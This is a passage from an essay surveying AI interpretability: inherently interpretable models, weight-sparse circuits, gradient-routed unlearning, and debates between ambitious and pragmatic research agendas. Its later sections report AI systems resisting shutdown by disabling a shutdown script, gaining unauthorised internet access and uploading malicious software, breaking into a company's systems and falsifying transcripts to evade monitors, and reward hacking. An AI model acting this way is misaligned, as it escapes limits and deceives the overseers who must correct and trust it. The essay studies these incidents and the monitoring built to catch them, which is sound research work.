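This is good evidence about the past but weaker evidence about what is possible. The record ends in 2023, when interpretability researchers had few tools. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated from models with at most 29 million weights. They measured what each invention contributed, not how its inventors thought of it. *Quantizable Transformers* and H3 show that researchers can at least use a diagnosis to decide where to search.

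The study also shows why small experiments can understate or overstate an advantage. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the models got better, while the benefit of pre-pretraining on English almost disappeared with more data. To show that a circuit or a set of features makes training more efficient, researchers would have to compare ordinary loss at several model sizes and count the resources used to find the circuit or features. Of the experiments on induction heads, Sabry and Belz's comes closest to doing this, and the models trained on ordinary text had lower perplexity at every size.

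## Can networks be trained to be readable from the start?

Most of the methods described so far start with a network trained only to do a task well. The alternative is to make readability a condition of training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that explanations added afterwards are unreliable because ordinary training does not encourage the structure they depend on. An SAE, for example, relies on the assumption that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, but the usual loss does not reward that structure.

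Training a network to be readable may make it less capable, and how much less depends on what developers want to be able to read.

### A vocabulary of concepts

Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, released the model Steerling-8B in February 2026 and published a technical report on it in June. The model has about 8 billion weights. It is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in tokens that have been replaced with a mask token. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the positions within a block in any order.

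Guide Labs needed a list of concepts before it could train the model. It used a language model to tag 44 million short passages with words and phrases, which gave about 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates until 33,732 concepts remained. Another model then labelled the training data with these concepts, passage by passage.

In a small study of 100 concepts, people saw only the words most typical of each concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of their responses, and that they did not in 17 per cent. On 34 of the concepts, people rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

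The concepts enter the network after its last layer. Normally the final vector h goes straight to the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, adds up the vectors of the named concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The second, û, does the same for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model develops by itself. The third, ε, is the remainder. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at any token.

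The training loss has three extra terms:

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, and L_concept is low when the named concepts match the labels. A label covers a whole passage, so the software calculates the probability that the concept occurs at least once in it. If a concept's activation is 0.5 at one token, 0.2 at another and 0 elsewhere, this probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. L_rec trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones miss, and L_indep discourages the two groups from duplicating each other. Training also deletes random parts of ε, so that the model relies on it less.

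### Tracing an output and correcting it

The score of a token y is the dot product of the final vector with the token's vector W_y, so it also splits into contributions. A concept with activation kᵢ and vector Kᵢ contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y). If a "sports" concept has an activation of 0.8 and its vector's dot product with W_y is 3, it adds 2.4 to the token's score. Adding up each concept's contributions over a passage gives a total by which the concepts can be ranked.

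The software finds which input tokens mattered by moving each token's vector step by step towards the mask token's vector and adding up the effects on the output. The mask is a natural way to represent missing information because Steerling's training used masked tokens throughout. An ordinary language model has no mask token, and its response to a blank may be arbitrary.

To find related training data, the software searches about 11 billion passages for the ones most similar to the output. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes the results as documents that "shaped" the output. Madsen and colleagues are more careful and claim only similarity. The model might have written the same thing without having seen those passages.

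Guide Labs gives the example of a prompt that leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices. A developer can look up which concepts contributed to the answer and suppress them while the model runs, without retraining it. The software subtracts the concept's direction from the activations in the later layers, then lowers the score ℓ of every token v that the concept promotes:

ℓ_v ← ℓ_v − s · ReLU(e_c·W_v)

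Here e_c is the concept's vector scaled to length 1, and s sets the strength. Without the ReLU, the subtraction would also raise the scores of tokens whose vectors point the opposite way. When the team suppressed a concept for academic publishing in this way, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

This is a form of steering that uses a vector from the model's own weights instead of one estimated afterwards. After pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts in a test never became active, however strongly the team steered towards them. The team then added short training phases that injected concepts and rewarded the model for expressing them. This improved steering from 1.02 to 1.15 on a combined measure of concept strength and text quality that runs from 0 to 2. Prompting the model had scored 1.16 before these phases, so steering with built-in concepts was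 no better than prompting. The test also measured how well the model adds a concept, whereas correcting a harmful answer usually means removing one.

### How much do the named concepts explain?

The three parts always add up to h, because ε is defined as the remainder. This would be true even if the concepts were useless, just as the error terms in an attribution graph guarantee a perfect match. We therefore need to know how large the parts are. Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a token's score as

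(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The average share was 0.876 before instruction tuning, which leaves about 12 per cent for ε. But the share counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute. If named concepts, unnamed concepts and ε contribute 6, 2.8 and 1.2, the share is 0.88 and named concepts make up 60 per cent of the total. The share is also 0.88 if they contribute 1, 7.8 and 1.2, but named concepts then make up only 10 per cent.

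The remainder, ε, also seems to matter. Dropping it would have automatically raised the share to 1, but doing so in a trial with a smaller model reduced capability so much that the team kept ε.

The unnamed concepts may still be readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding thousands of concepts that nobody had taught the model, including British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode. However, the design was supposed to make it unnecessary to find and name concepts after training.

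The names of the other concepts may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender, a problem known as concept leakage. They had a judge model rate how well the tokens that each concept promotes most strongly fit its name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This check would probably miss a second meaning that affects only tokens the concept promotes less strongly.

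A more basic limitation is that the concepts describe only the final vector, after all the layers have run. In the Dallas example, they might show that a "Texas" concept raised the score of "Austin", but not how the earlier layers got from Dallas to Texas. A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, compares the module to an SAE on the last layer and objects that the listed concepts may not cause the model's decisions. That seems too strong for the last step, where each concept's contribution is part of the score, but it is a fair objection if we want to know how the model reached its answer. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

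### The price of Steerling's concepts

To measure the penalty for adding the concept module, the team trained small diffusion models and ordinary next-token models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the penalty is small and stays fixed as scale increases. The module makes up about 89 per cent of a small model's 10 million weights, but only 4 per cent of Steerling's weights. All four of their readability measures improved with compute, including the concepts' share of the score. From the small models, the team predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72.

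The cleanest test at full size would be an identical model without the module. Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling with open models from other developers, which used 2 to 16 times more compute:

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of six benchmarks after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 27.9 |
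| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling's average is about 11 per cent below the mean of the other six, close to the team's own figure of roughly 10 per cent. After instruction tuning, it is 26 per cent below the mean of the other five, so "competitive" describes the base model better than the tuned one.

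We can't tell how much of the gap comes from making the model readable, because Steerling also had less compute and its pretraining data contained little mathematics and code. The team blames an overly aggressive masking schedule for a drop in MMLU scores during the second half of pretraining, which they later repaired.

### Networks made mostly of zeros

Steerling's concepts leave the inner layers as opaque as those of any other transformer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the layers themselves readable. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron typically reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream. The OpenAI team removed most of these connections by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training update and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in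 a thousand was nonzero.

They trained small models of this kind on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token.

The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. When the team froze the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed. The model therefore depended on these circuits and, unlike the XOR network, had no spare mechanism elsewhere.

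One circuit closes strings. If a Python string opens with a double quotation mark, it has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The model does this as follows:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
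3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the position with the largest key, which is the opening mark.
4. The head copies the value from there. A positive value favours a closing double mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

Suppose the attention score is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. Softmax then gives the opening mark 99.3 per cent of the attention. If the opening mark's value is −1, the head outputs about −0.99 and the model closes the string with a single mark.

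The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is a single non-zero weight. The circuit covers the whole computation, unlike the agreement circuit in pythia-1b, where the first layer remained unexplained. But its four main components have 41 connections in all, so they also take part in other computations, and some of the nodes respond to other things in ordinary code.

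Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens, but only 0.05 over 40. If the threshold for recognising a nested list were 0.15, the model would mistake the longer list for a simple one. The team found that long lists did cause this error. They also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may use a related method.

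### What the zeros cost

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary models of comparable capability. Modern chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so zeros scattered through a matrix save little work. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to ever produce a leading model.

In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but the team has had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Each of the three circuits the team examined by hand also took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team had picked these circuits because they looked simple.

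A sparse model might still help to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between the sparse model and an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's activations for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

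A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary models such as Pythia-70m. Cammarata claims that ordinary networks are already readable. Even if he is right about their neurons, the connections between them may still be too many and too tangled to follow.

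### Knowledge that developers can switch off

For some purposes, developers only need to know where a model stores its knowledge of a subject. Roland and colleagues, at AE Studio and Anthropic, choose the location in advance with a form of gradient routing called GRAM. For each sensitive subject, such as virology, they add a small module to every MLP. The layer's output is the sum of the outputs of the main MLP and any modules that are switched on.

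In one experiment, researchers trained a model of 800 million weights that had separate modules for topics such as virology. A text about virology ran through both the main MLP and the virology module. The resulting update always changed the module, but changed the rest of the network only half of the time. On a fifth of the batches of general text, the researchers switched on a randomly chosen module, so that the main network would learn to work with or without it. After training, they could remove the model's knowledge of virology by switching off the virology module.

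The natural baseline is a model that never saw the sensitive texts. Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A score of 1 means the model does as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it does as well as that model halfway through training.

The first test used children's stories and a model of 26 million weights. With the module for stories about aliens switched on, the model scored 0.99 on those stories. On stories about deadlines, whose module was switched off, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without such stories. The score does not fall to zero because most of what a model needs to predict a children's story is ordinary English.

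The 800-million-weight model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It closely matched five separately trained models while using a fifth of their total training compute. One of the five was trained without any of the four subjects, and each of the others was trained with one of them. The modules also work in combination, so a single model has 16 configurations.

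The team then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, as an attacker might. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as the models that had never seen the subject. A model treated with an unlearning method recovered most of the knowledge the method was meant to remove. A more determined attacker would probably recover more from GRAM too.

GRAM has a clear advantage over filtering when many labels are missing. With labels on only half of the data, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, where lower is better. Filtering scored 0.85 because the unlabelled sensitive texts stayed in the training set. When all the data had labels, GRAM did about as well as a simpler method that trains a model on general text, then adds a small fine-tuned adapter for each subject.

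The gap between removed and retained subjects, measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size, widened as the team scaled up from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones. The team has not tested whether the separation survives instruction tuning, and Anthropic does not use the method in its production models.

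### Readability against scale

| | What becomes readable | Main cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | The concepts that make up the final vector, only some of them named | Labels for over a trillion tokens; loss of capability uncertain | 8 billion weights |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Every step of a circuit for a simple task | 100 to 1,000 times more compute | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |
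| GRAM | Which module holds a subject | Labels by subject; up to 10 per cent more active MLP weights | 5 billion weights |

The method that reveals the most about a network's computation works only in the smallest models. Whether this limit matters depends on the purpose. A company can use GRAM to keep virology out of a public model without knowing what any neuron in the module does, but predicting an unfamiliar mistake requires a more detailed understanding, closer to that of the bracket circuit.

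Developers also have to choose these designs before they start an expensive training run, and small trials don't always predict how a design will work at full scale. The masking schedule that damaged Steerling's general knowledge had looked slightly better than the alternative in a model with a billion weights.

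## Is full understanding a sensible aim, or is partial understanding enough?

Researchers have explained almost all of a one-layer network that does modular addition, but only fragments of any commercial language model. Whether they should keep trying to explain the rest depends on what they want the explanation for. A single activation may be enough to show that a model is hiding something, but researchers can rule that out only if they know that no unexplained part of the network matters.

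### The case for aiming high

Amodei makes the best-known practical case in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argues that we can't tell whether a model is deceptive just by talking to it, any more than we can find terrorists by asking people if they are terrorists. He wants a "brain scan" with a high chance of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems, and scan it again to check whether the training had worked. Scans might also allow models to be used where the law now rules them out, such as in mortgage decisions, which lenders must be able to explain.

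Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

A scan that finds most problems requires much less than a full explanation of the network. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for pursuing the full explanation, partly because it would make hypotheses easier to tell apart. Programmers who look for a bug by printing a few values at a time learn little from each attempt. With a debugger, which lets them pause the program and inspect its state, they often discover that they had assumed something false. Being able to tell hypotheses apart would matter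 most for a scheming model, which might behave just like an honest one.

The other reason is that future AI will probably be very different from current models, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working on it without warning. If we know why the method works, we have a better idea of what would break it. The circuit for closing brackets is a small piece of evidence for this, because understanding it let researchers predict errors that ordinary models also made.

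The author thinks the field can measure its progress towards this goal. One test replaces a model's activations with values simulated from the explanation. Another, causal scrubbing, replaces them with values from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. The model should perform as well as before in both tests. Every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests that researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

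There has been progress by the weaker tests. A circuit published in 2022 for a simple language task had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 in total, and it did not explain the MLPs. OpenAI's weight-sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but OpenAI trained them to be readable, so the comparison is not quite fair. One hope is that researchers can build a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use what they learn to build a readable GPT-2.

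### A terabyte in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think full understanding is the wrong aim. They argue that large networks, like the weather and the mind, are complex systems with many weak connections between a huge number of parts. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

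They also argue that a leading model is too large for a short explanation to capture. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, we wouldn't have needed such a large model. A short explanation also has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

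The argument that a full explanation would be too big to understand seems weaker than it looks, because nobody has to keep all of it in mind at once. A million paragraphs, each about one behaviour, would take up a gigabyte, and people could look up the one they needed.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes a better objection, that full understanding is unattainable. To be certain that a paragraph about one behaviour is right, we have to examine the whole network again to show that nothing elsewhere overrides that behaviour. The XOR network, with its spare circuit, is an example. The commenter also doesn't see why we should call the aim ambitious if it is only to have better evidence than other methods provide.

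### Five disappointments, reconsidered

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list five lines of research that caused excitement and then disappointed, and conclude that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Some of the examples have held up better than others.

Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, produces images that show what activates a neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that neurons often respond to several unrelated things. This objection is now somewhat weaker, since both Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap found neurons easier to interpret than earlier researchers had assumed. Their results support studying neurons more than they support using these images to do so.

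Researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the same problem about Goodfire's recent research on neurons. Interpretability was originally meant, in part, to explain harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, but a neuron's label may be least reliable on text unlike any in the study that produced it.

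Some kinds of saliency map barely change when researchers randomise layers of the network, and Hendrycks and Hiscott dismiss saliency maps for this reason. The simplest kind, which uses the plain gradient, does change, and the gradient was one of the more useful tools in the Pando test. Testing methods on randomised networks is still worthwhile, because automatic descriptions of SAE latents later failed a similar check.

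The fourth example is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Finding the parts involved in one task took months, and those parts explained less of the model's behaviour when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, two months before Hendrycks and Hiscott published their essay, Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in a commercial model, and analysing a short prompt now takes hours rather than months. This makes the objection about effort much weaker, but the explanations are still partial, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge.

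DeepMind's negative results on detecting harmful intent with SAEs, the last example, have held up, but they cover only one use. Nanda, whose team ran the test, says SAEs do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want, but are "actually pretty great" at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of. OpenAI's discovery of the "toxic persona" latent is an example of the latter. In Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson still describe SAEs as a valuable tool.

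"Roughly nonexistent" is therefore now too harsh. But several of the practical successes came from methods close to representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Representation engineering, which includes steering vectors, reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing the mechanism behind them. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that a real MRI shows which areas of a brain are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

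They credit representation engineering with, among other things, making models unlearn dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that such knowledge is often only hidden, which is a reason for caution. The finding also supports the detailed approach, since studying individual neurons helped to explain what the usual tests had missed.

### The simplest method that works

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal, for reasons set out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant errors, and networks compensate when researchers delete a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models also increasingly act through long conversations, random sampling and software tools, so there is more to explain than a single pass through the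 network. The team doesn't rule out that ambitious research will succeed, and doesn't want it to stop. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision "probably dead".

The team instead recommends the following procedure:

1. Pick a goal that would help to make advanced AI safe, which they call a North Star. An example is that models should behave the same whether or not they think someone is testing them.
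2. Find a proxy task, something measurable on a current model that would be real evidence of progress towards the goal. Here it could be suppressing test awareness in a model that has it.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, probes and steering. Develop a new method only if these fail.

The team followed this approach when it investigated why models sometimes resist being switched off. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems in a computer terminal when a message warned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it did this out of confusion rather than self-preservation, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took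 priority over everything else, Gemini always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, the method that deletes unwanted concepts while a model trains, also came from a project of this kind. Every training example contained a misleading cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They first tried deleting directions from the gradient. This failed, as we would expect from Goodfire's later warning. Because the task was clear, they could discard the idea and look for a better one.

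A proxy task can also mislead. The DeepMind team describes a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss any model that lies without writing such a statement. The team therefore recommends regularly checking how a task might differ from the real goal.

Some critics think the procedure would screen out the most important discoveries. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

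The DeepMind team's favourite example gives its critics some support. By the team's account, the experiment on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 started when Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, not from a proxy task. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way. The DeepMind team thinks this works for his group because it has good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to find. Most researchers do not have that access.

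### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team also changed direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be a full understanding of the mechanisms in neural networks. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models think at different levels of abstraction. One reason for the change is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey's other reasons concern a growing need for interpretability.

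Newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, a monitor that reads only text will miss more.

Anthropic has more incidents to investigate. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. One happened in January but went unnoticed until August. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository.

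The transcripts show what Claude did, but they are less conclusive about whether it still believed it was in a simulation at that point or had noticed that the systems were real and carried on anyway. The first would mainly call for safer test environments, and the second for changes to the model. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames this and a similar incident on its security, but also on its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

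Investigators don't always have the means to look inside the model they are investigating. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched OpenAI's 51-page report and a 91-page report by the evaluation group METR, and found no mention of activations or interpretability. METR's investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model involved. They found that the agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

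The case supports both sides. OpenAI was not running its current monitor at the time, but says the monitor, which reads written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. So a black-box method would probably have been enough to catch these agents. But they were already tampering with the evidence such a method relies on, and it is much less obvious how an agent would edit a record of its own activations.

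Developers now use interpretability mainly in testing before release, where it can help explain odd behaviour, as in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in investigations after an incident, where it can help establish the cause, and during use, where it can provide a warning. Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text. According to Lindsey, these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence, so they supplement others that read the model's output. Other companies are working on similar tools. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect cheating in real time, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in such results. OpenAI has held talks about buying Goodfire or working with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

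This is a long way from Amodei's brain scan. His target was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which is only weeks away, and Anthropic has at best met part of it. The audits with neuron readings succeeded often enough to count as "most", but only on behaviours planted in a small model. With natural language autoencoders and no access to the training data, the auditor usually failed, so detection there was not reliable.

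### What would change their minds

Amodei's target is the easiest to test because it has a date, the end of 2027. If Anthropic still can't use interpretability as a main defence by then, the target will have been too optimistic, though his longer forecast runs to between 2030 and 2035.

The DeepMind team says it would be delighted if a complicated method, including one from ambitious reverse engineering, verifiably worked on an important task. Its position would be weakened if detailed knowledge of mechanisms repeatedly let researchers solve problems that they couldn't solve with prompts, probes or steering. It would also be weakened if methods that did well on proxy tasks kept failing on the next generation of models, because that would mean the tasks were poor proxies.

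It is harder to say what would refute the ambitious view. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* concedes that full understanding may be impossible but sets no deadline. A supporter in the comments considers an approach promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. The strict tests do provide a way to measure progress. If the results stayed at zero for years, or if fully explaining GPT-1 did not help explain GPT-2, continuing would be hard to justify.

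Hendrycks and Hiscott don't name a result that would convince them, but they want the field to get as much attention as its track record deserves. By that standard, they should reconsider if an explanation of a large model held up on new datasets and predicted rare failures before anyone had seen them. The explanation of the bracket circuit predicted such failures in advance, but only in a tiny model.

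A competition could test several of these views at once. Researchers would plant hidden behaviours in a strong model, using several training methods, and give three teams equal time and computing power to find them. The first team would see only the model's text, the second could also use probes and steering, and the third could trace circuits as well. If the third team found no more than the second, circuit tracing would be hard to justify as a way to audit models. If the third team found behaviours that the others missed, the pragmatists would have the kind of evidence they ask for.
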